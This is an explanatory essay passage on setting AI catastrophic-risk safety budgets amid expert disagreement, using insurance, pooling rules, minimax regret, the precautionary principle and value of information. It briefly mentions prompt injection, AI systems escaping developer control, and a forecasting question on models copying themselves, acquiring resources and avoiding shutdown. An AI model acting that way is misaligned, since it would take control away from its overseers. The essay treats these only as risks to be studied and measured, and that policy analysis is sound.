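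An AI catastrophe could also affect most of an insurer's customers at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business use, according to Trout and colleagues, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims. Spreading the risk over more insurers helps, but the largest losses would exceed what they could cover together. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital in total, and a $20 trillion loss would be about 18 times that.

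Financial markets have a related weakness. In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), investors account for their own exposure to an economy-wide loss, but each treats the probability of that loss as fixed, ignoring how their own investment in AI raises it. Prices can therefore reflect a shared risk correctly without reducing it enough.

Insurance prices cannot measure the risk of human extinction. A policy against it would never pay out, because nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer would profit at any price above zero and a buyer would get nothing, so the price would be close to zero whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in ten. Trout accepts that extinction is uninsurable but argues that smaller catastrophes probably share some of its causes, so preventing them should also reduce the risk of extinction. That is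 plausible for a system that escapes its developer's control, but less so for a danger that gives no warning on a smaller scale.

### Requiring precautions without pricing the extreme risk

Insurers can also influence safety without a good estimate of the probability, by refusing to cover anyone who fails to take certain precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to use a second proof of identity as well as a password. An AI insurer could require defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire risk, and lawmakers later wrote some of its standards into building codes.

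Where insurance is compulsory, insurers have more power over a developer when they can refuse cover than when they can only offer a discount. A developer that ignores a discount misses a saving smaller than its premium, but one that cannot get cover has to stop operating. To stay insured, a developer may therefore accept precautions that cost far more than its premium.

The evidence that such requirements work is encouraging but mixed. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years among insured companies and by 250 percent across the economy. Careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance, which could explain part of the difference. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that AI insurers would do much better than cyber insurers, who have struggled to tell safer customers from riskier ones.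 Trout replies that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage it from expanding too fast, and that an insurer can demand basic precautions without ranking its customers.

In the worked case, suppose insurers require precautions that cost the industry $1 billion a year, or 0.5 percent of development cost, and that work as well as the formula assumes. Over the decade they cost $10 billion and remove about 18 percent of the preventable risk. The middle group values that reduction at $18 billion and the pessimistic group at $181 billion, so both would support the requirement even though their estimates of the danger differ tenfold. The optimistic group values it at less than $2 billion and would object. The middle and pessimistic groups would disagree about a requirement of $10 billion a year, which is far above the middle group's best budget. Insurers can enforce a minimum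 that most parties accept, but they cannot decide how far above it to go without estimating the disputed probability.

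## Choosing a budget when experts disagree about the probability

In the worked case, the cost-benefit calculation gives a budget of nothing, $3.5 billion a year or $15 billion a year, depending on which group of experts society believes. To settle on one budget, society could combine the three probabilities into a single figure and apply the marginal rule to that, or keep them separate and compare how badly each budget would turn out if each group were right.

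Experts disagree even about well-studied risks. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) describes a 70-year-old smoker whose estimated ten-year risk of heart disease ranged from 25 to 53 percent across five online calculators, even though the calculators' designers had data on many past patients.

Most economists take the Bayesian view that a decision-maker should adopt some probability even when experts disagree. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if they held one. Gilboa and Marinacci reply that the proof doesn't establish which probability to hold. They doubt that basing an important decision on an arbitrary number is more rational than admitting ignorance.

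### Averaging the probabilities

The arithmetic average of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent is 3.7 percent. At that probability, the first dollar of safety spending prevents $7.40 of loss, and the best budget is $10 billion a year. The geometric average (the cube root of the three figures' product) is 1 percent, which lowers the best budget to $3.5 billion. Statisticians usually take the geometric average of the odds instead (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which gives almost the same probability, 1.03 percent.

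The two averages differ because one adds the estimates and the other multiplies them. The pessimistic group supplies 10 of the 11.1 percentage points in the sum, and the optimistic group could lower its estimate to zero with hardly any effect on that total. Multiplication depends on the ratios between estimates. The optimistic group's estimate is one-tenth of the middle group's and the pessimistic group's is ten times the middle group's, so they cancel out.

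Which average is right depends on why the experts disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the arithmetic average is correct when one of several alternative cases holds and each source gives the probability for its own case. That fits the dispute over whether advanced AI is a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. If each group is equally likely to have the right model, the chance of catastrophe is 3.7 percent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the same method when one expert says 1 percent, another says 10 percent, and the listener doesn't know whom to trust. The arithmetic average is 5.5 percent, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2 percent.

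According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the geometric average of experts' forecasts typically does better than the arithmetic average on real-world data, perhaps because it gives more weight to low probabilities. But researchers can only score forecasts of events whose outcomes they know, so this is weak evidence about which average to use for an unprecedented catastrophe.

Neither average is right if the groups hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose all three started at 0.1 percent, and the middle and pessimistic groups then each learned something alarming that nobody else knew. Combining their evidence would give about 53 percent, far above any group's estimate. If all three had started at 10 percent, and the optimistic and middle groups had each learned something reassuring, the combined chance would be about one in 11,000. These figures come from multiplying the odds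 and correcting for the shared starting point. Tammet and colleagues show that this is the right method for independent evidence. AI experts mostly know the same published arguments, so their evidence is probably much less independent than in these examples.

The main objection to any average is that someone has to choose the weights. Climate scientists often give every climate model equal weight, but *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) says this assumption lacks a compelling foundation. Equal weights also make the result depend on how people are divided into groups. If nine more groups shared the optimistic group's estimate of 0.1 percent, the arithmetic average would fall to 1 percent and the budget to $3.5 billion. The geometric average would fall to about 0.18 percent, too low to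 justify any spending.

### Planning for the worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that needs no weights. Applied literally to the worked case, it gives a budget of zero. A catastrophe remains possible at every level of spending, so the worst outcome is always a loss of $20 trillion plus whatever society has spent on safety, and spending nothing minimises that total.

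The rule is more sensible when applied to probabilities instead of outcomes, a version Gilboa and Schmeidler set out in 1989. The decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities, calculates each option's expected result under each of them, and judges the option by its worst expected result. In the worked case, expected costs are highest at every budget if the pessimistic group is right, so under this rule society should adopt that group's budget of $15 billion a year.

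This rule describes how many people behave when they don't know the odds. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg proposed an experiment in which one urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second urn can explain that preference, but people would have it if they judged each bet by the worst possible proportion.

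A central objection to planning for the worst case, reported by Puppe and Schlag (2006), is that it focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs regardless of how low they are. In the worked case, the $15 billion budget wastes about $140 billion over the decade if the optimistic group is right, but this waste doesn't affect the choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that treating Ellsberg's preferences as rational also leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding useful information.

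*A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002) offers a less extreme rule. The decision-maker weights each expert by credibility and calculates the expected result of every option under each expert's probability. The decision-maker then adjusts these results so that bad ones count for more, and averages them using the weights. The rule gives the ordinary average if no adjustment is made, and becomes planning for the worst case if aversion to ambiguity is unlimited.

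With equal starting weights, this rule gives a budget between $10 billion and $15 billion a year in the worked case. If the adjustment gave the pessimistic group a weight of 60 percent and the others 20 percent each, the budget would be $12.6 billion. Klibanoff and colleagues see it as an advantage that their model separates people's beliefs from their caution, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's set of probabilities combines the two. To set a public budget, however, the parties would have to agree on how credible the experts are and how cautious to be, because the rule doesn't specify either.

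### Minimising the largest regret

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight. Under the minimax-regret rule, which Savage introduced in 1951, the decision-maker finds the largest possible regret for each option and picks the option where it is smallest. In the worked case, regret is measured in expected costs, as if society later learned which group's probability was correct.

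| Yearly budget | Regret if the optimistic group is right | Regret if the middle group is right | Regret if the pessimistic group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $15 billion | $800 billion |
| $3.5 billion | $30 billion | 0 | $332 billion |
| $5 billion | $44 billion | $2 billion | $218 billion |
| $8.3 billion | $75 billion | $17 billion | $75 billion |
| $10 billion | $91 billion | $29 billion | $36 billion |
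| $15 billion | $140 billion | $70 billion | 0 |

As the budget rises, regret over wasted money increases in the optimistic column and regret over avoidable losses falls in the pessimistic column. At about $8.3 billion a year, each regret is about $75 billion over the decade. Any other budget makes one of them larger, so $8.3 billion is the minimax-regret choice.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners often prefer minimax regret to planning for the worst case. If every option does badly in some disaster scenario, a worst-case planner chooses whichever does slightly better there, even if it does much worse in every other scenario. Regret ignores costs that no decision could have avoided. In a test with random costs between 0 and 1, two equally likely scenarios and three options, the average cost was 0.329 under minimax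 regret and 0.343 under the worst-case rule.

Minimax regret can also be used when experts disagree about more than probability. DeCanio and colleagues applied it to six climate models and seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent, without ranking any of the 42 combinations as more likely or more ethical than the others. Of the 43 policies they compared, the rule favoured ones based on a discount rate of about 2 percent. For most of the cost and damage assumptions, the policy it selected kept warming below 2°C. Gan uses the rule in a similar way to choose what share of compute should go to safety.

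In the worked case, suppose people also disagree about whether safety spending is as effective as the case assumes or only a tenth as effective. The worst-case budget rises from $15 billion to $35 billion a year, because the worst combination is now a high risk that is expensive to reduce. The minimax-regret budget barely changes, from $8.3 billion to $8.4 billion, because it also takes into account how much heavy spending would waste if the optimists were right.

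Minimax regret still uses very little of the available information. Anderson and Zachary show that when the decision is a single number, such as a budget, at most two scenarios determine the answer. In the worked case these are the two extreme groups, so removing the middle group would not change the budget. Society acts as if the pessimistic group had a 25 percent chance of being right and the optimistic group 75 percent, although nobody chose those weights. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use minimax regret to avoid arbitrary probabilities often make an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios.

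Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the answer. Suppose society could halt AI development for the decade, which would remove the whole risk but cost $800 billion in lost benefits. If the pessimistic group is right, a halt is $400 billion better than the best safety budget, so the regret for every budget in that case rises by $400 billion. The halt itself would not be chosen, because it would cause $780 billion of regret if the optimistic group were right. But adding it raises the budget with the smallest maximum regret from $8.3 billion to $15 billion a year. Anyone who wanted a larger budget could therefore get it by having the halt added to the list of options.

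### Losses with no upper limit

All these calculations fix the loss at $20 trillion, although an AI catastrophe could be far worse. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, studied the case where the possible harm has no known limit. Limited data leave people uncertain about how strongly the climate responds to emissions. This uncertainty fattens the tail of the probability distribution, so the chance of more extreme outcomes falls only slowly. Under Weitzman's dismal theorem, if the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, the expected loss is infinite, and so is the amount society should be willing to pay to avoid it.

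Suppose the middle group in the worked case also allows for larger catastrophes, each ten times as costly as the one before, and that safety spending prevents them equally well. If each is a twentieth as likely as the one before, the expected losses are $200 billion, $100 billion, $50 billion and so on, which add up to $400 billion. The group's best budget then rises from $3.5 billion to $6.9 billion a year. If each is a fifth as likely, the expected losses are $200 billion, $400 billion, $800 billion and so on, with no finite total. Each further catastrophe then adds about $3.5 billion or more to the best yearly budget, so the budget has no upper limit.

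Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's preferences. For example, the expected loss is infinite only if the value of one more dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. The economist Robert Pindyck thought this condition made little sense, and showed in the same year that if that value has any upper limit, willingness to pay is finite even when the tail is fat. A thin tail can then sometimes justify more spending than a fat one.

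The value of a statistical life provides one possible limit on the loss. At $10 million per person, losing everyone now alive would cost roughly $80,000 trillion. The middle group's list would therefore stop at the fourth catastrophe, which costs $20,000 trillion, and its best budget would be $17 billion a year. That is finite but still nearly five times the group's original budget. Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities to consider when making political decisions.

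Philosophers have a similar objection to expected value, often called Pascal's mugging. Someone who counts future generations could describe a loss of a million times as many lives as there are people now alive. Even at odds of one in a billion, the expected loss would be $80 trillion, 40 times the pessimistic group's figure for the worked case. The budget would then depend almost entirely on a possibility that hardly anyone takes seriously. Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold would avoid this, but any threshold is arbitrary, and people can divide one large risk into many small ones that each fall below it.

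This complaint is weak against the worked case, where the optimistic group's 0.1 percent over ten years is about one in 10,000 a year. That is close to an American's yearly risk of dying in a road accident, which governments spend a great deal to reduce. The complaint is stronger against arguments that rest on a tiny chance of saving vast numbers of future people.

### The precautionary principle

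Many environmental laws and treaties deal with uncertain dangers through the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that might cause harm.

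Neither version of the precautionary principle produces a budget for the worked case. The Rio wording rules out waiting until the three groups agree, but it requires only cost-effective measures, and the groups disagree about which measures those are. The stronger Wingspread wording would require developers to show that AI is safe. They could not do this, because half of the risk remains however much they spend, so this wording leads to a ban.

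Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both carry risks. Suppose a ten-year halt to AI development would delay medicines that could have saved 100,000 people. At $10 million a life, the delay would cost $1 trillion. The strong version forbids both developing AI, because it might cause a catastrophe, and halting it, because people would die for lack of medicines. Even the $15 billion budget carries such a risk, since $150 billion spent on saving lives in other ways at $10 million each would save 15,000 people.

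Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the dangers. They notice a new technology's possible harms more readily than the benefits they would lose without it, and they often assume that nature is safer than anything people make. Sunstein accepts that the principle can still do some good by drawing governments' attention to neglected risks.

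Narrower versions of the precautionary principle avoid the contradiction by applying to only some dangers. Sunstein (2012) rebuilds the principle in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, beginning with catastrophic risks. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed that people should plan for the worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about what they would give up by being cautious, and the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants a worst-case approach to regulation.

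Gardiner's conditions support a large safety budget more clearly than they support a halt. Spending $150 billion over ten years is a small sacrifice compared with a $20 trillion loss. A halt would mean giving up medicines that would have saved 100,000 people, which is much harder to describe as something people care little about. But a narrow principle that meets these conditions amounts to the worst-case rule with conditions attached, so it leads to the same budget of $15 billion a year and depends just as much on the most pessimistic estimate.

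### Adding a fourth group

Suppose a fourth group of experts joins the worked case and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent. This estimate alone would justify spending $23 billion a year. The table also gives the budgets if the fourth group instead puts the chance at one in a million.

| Rule | Original three groups | With a group at 50% | With a group at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
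| Arithmetic average | $10 billion | $17.1 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Geometric average | $3.5 billion | $8.4 billion | 0 |
| Worst case | $15 billion | $23 billion | $15 billion |
| Minimax regret | $8.3 billion | $14.6 billion | $8.1 billion |

Including the group that puts the probability at 50 percent raises every budget by $5 billion to $8 billion a year. The arithmetic average of the probabilities rises from 3.7 to 15.3 percent, and the largest regret under the minimax rule rises from $75 billion to $136 billion. Including a group of very confident optimists changes the budgets much less, except under the geometric average, where the budget falls to zero. Under the worst-case and minimax-regret rules, a new extreme estimate has its full effect even if only one person holds it. Because of diminishing returns, though, even certainty of a catastrophe would raise the worst-case budget only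 to about $26 billion.

Somebody therefore has to decide whose estimates to admit, and none of the rules helps with that. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, suggest admitting possibilities by degree. A decision-maker gives each possibility a membership between 0 and 1 and multiplies the regret it could cause by that number. Unlike probabilities, memberships need not add up to one, so the decision-maker can admit a new possibility without lowering the memberships of the others.

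Suppose the three original groups have full membership. If the group at 50 percent has a membership of 0.1, the minimax-regret budget stays at about $8.3 billion a year. It rises to $12.8 billion at a membership of 0.5 and to the $14.6 billion in the table at full membership. Partial membership therefore allows options between ignoring the new group and treating it like the others. But people who disagree about whether a 50 percent estimate is credible will probably disagree about its membership too, and Dominitz and Manski leave open whether real decision-makers will find the idea useful.

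The list may also leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. *'We simply do not know'* distinguishes this ignorance from Knightian uncertainty, where only the probabilities are missing. Dominitz and Manski represent it with one extra, unlabelled possibility. The decision-maker only has to set limits on how much better one option could be than another if that possibility came true. This gives the precautionary principle a definite form, in which the decision-maker chooses the safer option if its advantage against the unknown danger, multiplied by that danger's membership, exceeds its extra cost in the cases people can describe.

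If the middle group is otherwise right, spending $15 billion a year instead of $3.5 billion costs an extra $70 billion over the decade, after subtracting the losses it prevents. With a membership of 0.01 for the unknown danger, the larger budget is worth choosing only if it would prevent at least $7 trillion more in losses from that danger. Safety work that helps against many kinds of failure, such as developing ways to shut a system down quickly, could plausibly prevent that much, though work aimed at a single kind of failure probably could not.

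## Paying for information before committing the rest of the budget

The rules for choosing between disputed probabilities treat the dispute as fixed. Society could instead spend some of the money on a study to find out which group of experts is right, then allocate the rest. Decision analysts have a standard way to calculate how much such a study is worth.

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* sets out the main definitions. Robert Schlaifer (1959) measured the value of information as the expected gain in money from learning an uncertain outcome before choosing. Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) instead measured the gain in expected satisfaction, and Ronald Howard (1967) used the highest price the decision-maker should pay. These measures can differ for someone who dislikes risk, but they agree in the worked case because an extra dollar is worth the same whatever the outcome.

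Under all of these definitions, information is worth money only if it could change the decision. University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a set of lecture notes, describes an investor who already plans to buy a high-risk stock. An infallible expert predicts that the market will rise, and the investor buys the stock as planned. Paying the expert makes sense only because the expert might have predicted a fall. Similarly, a test of an AI model has no value for setting the budget if every possible result would leave the budget unchanged, although it may still help engineers fix the model.

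### What it is worth to know which group is right

If society gives the three groups in the worked case equal weight, the average chance of catastrophe is 3.7 percent and the best budget is $10 billion a year. Over the decade, society would spend $100 billion on safety and still face an expected loss of $420 billion, for an expected total cost of $520 billion.

If society could learn which group was right before setting the budget, it would choose a different amount in each case.

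| Group that is right | Best yearly budget | Safety spending over ten years | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0 | 0 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Middle | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | $150 billion | $185 billion |
| Pessimistic | $15 billion | $150 billion | $1,050 billion | $1,200 billion |

Before the study, each row is equally likely, so the expected total cost is the average of the last column, about $468 billion. That is $52 billion less than $520 billion. This difference is the expected value of perfect information, the most society should pay to learn the truth before choosing.

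The previous section's three regrets for a $10 billion budget also average $52 billion. Linköping University's *The value of information* states the general rule that perfect information is worth the expected regret of the best choice available without it.

A less ambitious study that showed only whether the pessimistic group was right could achieve most of this. There is a one in three chance that the group is right, in which case society would spend $15 billion a year at a total cost of $1,200 billion. If it is wrong, the optimistic and middle groups remain, with an average estimate of 0.55 percent. The best budget would then be about $0.5 billion a year and the total cost $110 billion. The expected cost with the study is one third of $1,200 billion plus two thirds of $110 billion, or $473 billion, so the study is worth $47 billion. A study that showed only whether the middle group was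 right would be worth just $11 billion.

### Errors and delay

No real study would be that reliable. Suppose a test of whether the pessimistic group is right is correct 80 percent of the time. An alarming result raises the chance that the group is right from one third to two thirds, and raises the best budget to about $13 billion a year. A reassuring result lowers the chance to one ninth and the best budget to $5.8 billion a year. With the test, the expected total cost is $507 billion, so the test is worth $13 billion, little more than a quarter of what a perfect one would be worth.

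| Accuracy of the test | Value |
|---|---|
| 100% | $47 billion |
| 90% | $25 billion |
| 80% | $13 billion |
| 60% | $1.3 billion |

Delay also makes the information less valuable, by an amount that depends on what society does in the meantime. Suppose catastrophe is equally likely in every year of the decade, and each year's spending reduces only that year's risk. If society spends $10 billion a year while it waits, perfect information that arrives after five years is worth $26 billion, half the original sum. If it spends nothing while it waits, its expected cost is $74 billion a year instead of $52 billion. After about two years, that extra cost exceeds the value of the information. A shortage of evidence can therefore justify paying for a study, but not, in this case, suspending the rest of the safety budget until the results come in.

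### Irreversible choices

Waiting for information is most valuable when one of the choices is permanent. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that leaving future learning out of a calculation biases it towards irreversible steps. For example, a valley left wild this year can still be flooded for a reservoir next year, but the flooding can't be undone. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open its option value.

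A developer faces this problem when it considers publishing a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies. Suppose publication would benefit society by $3 billion a year for two years, but there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a dangerous ability that would cause $50 billion of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of $1 billion, or $6 billion of benefits minus $5 billion of expected harm. If a year of testing would reveal the ability, waiting has an expected value of $2.7 billion, because there is a 90 percent chance that the model can be published for the second year. Someone who only compared publishing now with never publishing would approve the release, even though testing first has a higher expected value.

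Society can't recover money spent on safety if the optimistic group turns out to be right, which is a reason to wait until more is known, but it also can't undo a catastrophe, which is a reason to spend early. With equal weights in the worked case, the case for spending early is stronger, because spending $10 billion in a year prevents about $32 billion of expected loss. If the optimistic group is right, the same spending prevents less than $1 billion, but society can cut the budget as soon as the evidence arrives, so it risks only the money spent up to then.

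Economists have applied the same reasoning to how fast society should adopt AI, and have reached opposite conclusions. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be harmful, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe. A sector should switch when its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back.

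Suppose AI would bring one sector an extra $1 billion a year. If a disaster struck, there would be an even chance that the sector could not switch back, and being trapped would cost $150 billion. If the chance of a disaster is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is $1.5 billion a year, so the sector should wait. It should switch once society's estimate of that chance falls below about 1.3 percent. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt AI first, and under weak conditions adoption speeds up only when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

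In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, slower adoption can be better when a technology improves faster. The technology's potential damage grows with its abilities, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too fast. They find that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. A government that can't set such taxes could still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

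Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that regulators may learn nothing just by waiting. In Gans's model, they discover harm only by letting people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose full adoption brings $100 billion of benefits in each of two periods but causes $200 billion of harm in each if the technology is harmful, and a dollar counts the same in both periods. At a 60 percent chance of harm, full adoption loses $20 billion on average in the first period, but it also reveals whether the technology is harmful. If adoption is reversible, society continues only if the technology is safe, which adds an expected $40 billion in the second period. Full adoption in the first period is then worthwhile despite its expected loss.

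If adoption is irreversible, the conclusion changes. With the same payoffs and a 60 percent chance of harm, society should not adopt at all. At 40 percent it should adopt three quarters of the way in the first period, and go further only if no harm appears. (These figures come from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft, since two of its printed formulas don't match its own algebra.)

The disagreement is mostly about where people can learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises Gans's view that misinformation, disruption to education and job losses are hard to assess without real use. This view is persuasive for harms that start small and are reversible, but much less so for the worked case, in which the evidence of danger might be two million deaths. Gans separates these kinds of harm, saying that most fears of catastrophe concern future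 general AI, not the systems of the time.

Passively waiting would also teach society little about the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose society starts with equal weights in the worked case, spends nothing on safety and survives the decade. The pessimistic group gave survival a 90 percent chance, so its weight falls only from 33 to 31 percent. Whether adoption is fast or slow, somebody has to pay for tests that provide more information than the absence of disaster does.

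### How far evidence could close the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such tests in its exercise with people from opposite ends of the debate, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. According to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, and the 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in video calls, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

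The two groups' estimates hardly changed. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously, not to the sceptics' arguments.

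The participants and organisers also collected about 250 ideas for events that might change people's minds, nearly all observable by 2030. They turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would then believe about catastrophe, which let the organisers calculate how much they could expect each answer to narrow the gap.

The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents gave estimates 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer was expected to narrow that gap by about one point, or roughly 5 percent. Much of the narrowing would come from a negative result, which would slightly reassure the concerned participants.

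Learning the answers to some popular questions, such as whether American economic growth would average 4 percent or whether the government would require tests before release, would not have changed the median participant's estimate on either side. Other questions would widen the gap. If several well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the danger, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent and the median sceptic's would stay the same.

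These figures measure changes in belief, which can differ greatly from changes in a budget. Rosenberg and colleagues call the sceptic in the typical pair Blake and the concerned participant Yael. Blake's estimate would be 0.22 percent if METR found the abilities and 0.196 percent if it did not. In the worked case, the best budget is zero for any estimate below 0.5 percent, so the answer is worth nothing to Blake. Yael's estimates would be 30.5 and 19.4 percent respectively, which changes the best budget by about $2 billion a year and makes the answer worth about $1.2 billion.

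The median sceptic thought a positive result only 1 percent likely, but would respond to one by raising their estimated probability of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. In the worked case, that would raise the best budget from zero to $3.5 billion a year, so knowing the result is worth about $150 million even to someone who expects it to be negative.

Much of the disagreement is about timing, which evidence from before 2030 can't settle. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years was 40 percent, and the sceptics' was 30 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

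### Which measurements to pay for

A result helps decide between two groups' views only if the groups gave it different probabilities. On the METR question, the median concerned participant gave a positive result a 25 percent chance and the median sceptic gave it 1 percent, so a neutral observer should count a positive result as strong evidence for the concerned side. A negative result would be much weaker evidence for the sceptics, because the concerned side also thought it likely.

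This is a good reason to fund risk evaluations, which test whether models have dangerous abilities. In the worked case, suppose the pessimistic group gives a positive result a 25 percent chance and the other two groups give it 1 percent. If the three groups start with equal weights, society's best budget rises from $10 billion to $14.6 billion a year after a positive result and falls to $9.2 billion after a negative one. The test is worth about $3.2 billion if the result comes immediately, more than 300 times the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of up to $10 million. But the forecasts behind this estimate date from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

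Data on incidents could persuade people whom theory doesn't. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and used the interviews to write 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters, nearly all superforecasters, then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their view of the risk of extinction. The questions that could be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Both experts and superforecasters found questions about concrete harms informative, whereas questions about whether AI systems were aligned mattered mainly to the experts. With so few forecasters, these results are only suggestive.

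An incident database is more useful if it includes near misses and records the cause of each incident, particularly whether a system acted against its operators' instructions. A count of disasters alone would not be enough. Experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave similar chances to an AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, so such an event would give an observer almost no reason to believe one group over the other. The forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

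Trials of safety methods can also show how effective safety spending is. Suppose society uses the average risk of 3.7 percent and sees even odds that safety work is as effective as the worked case assumes or only a tenth as effective. Without a trial, the best budget is $8.4 billion a year and the expected total cost is $645 billion. If a trial first showed which was true, society would spend $10 billion a year in the more effective case and nothing in the other. The expected cost would fall to $630 billion, so the trial is worth about $15 billion.

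Knowing which experts are right would be worth more than a trial of safety methods, but a trial is easier to run. Researchers can train a model to misbehave, apply a safety method and measure how often the method catches the misbehavior. They could also record whether the method makes models more capable, which matters for setting a fixed safety share. According to the cost-benefit calculation, if safety work proved only a tenth as effective, the middle group in the worked case would cut its safety budget, while the pessimistic group would raise its own.

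### Disputed weights, late results and different readings

To decide what a study is worth, society first has to judge how likely each group is to be right, which is the question the study is meant to answer. In the worked case, someone who weights the groups equally should pay up to $52 billion for perfect information. Someone who gives the optimistic group 80 percent of the weight and splits the rest equally should pay up to $56 billion, but someone who gives the pessimistic group 90 percent should pay at most $10 billion. Anyone certain that one group is right should pay nothing, so the most committed people on each side have no reason to help fund a study. People who are unsure can still agree that one is worthwhile without agreeing on the weights.

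A budget-setter may also have no sensible weights to start from. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. Its example is a die on which one face is known to have a star and three others might have one. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one sixth to four sixths, and a single number hides that range. A budget-setter can still calculate a study's value at both ends of such a range and fund the study if it is worth its cost at both. If it is worth its cost at only one end, the calculation doesn't settle whether to fund it.

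Results can also come too late. Most of the questions in the adversarial collaboration were due to be answered by 2030. If the decade in the worked case began in 2026, an answer at the end of 2030 would arrive halfway through and lose half its value, or more if the danger came early. Forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress before. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and domain experts 8.6 percent.

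Across the 38 tournament questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so such results don't show whose risk estimates to trust. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the questions about AI progress, but expecting fast progress doesn't make their estimates of catastrophic risk correct.

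Even when evidence arrives in time, people may read it differently. Some concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration said that a positive METR result would make them less worried, because it would show that testers could catch dangerous abilities early. Others would be more worried, because those abilities would have arrived sooner than they expected. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed to the many species that died out after humans arrived. For both sides, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people who already shared their views would change their minds.

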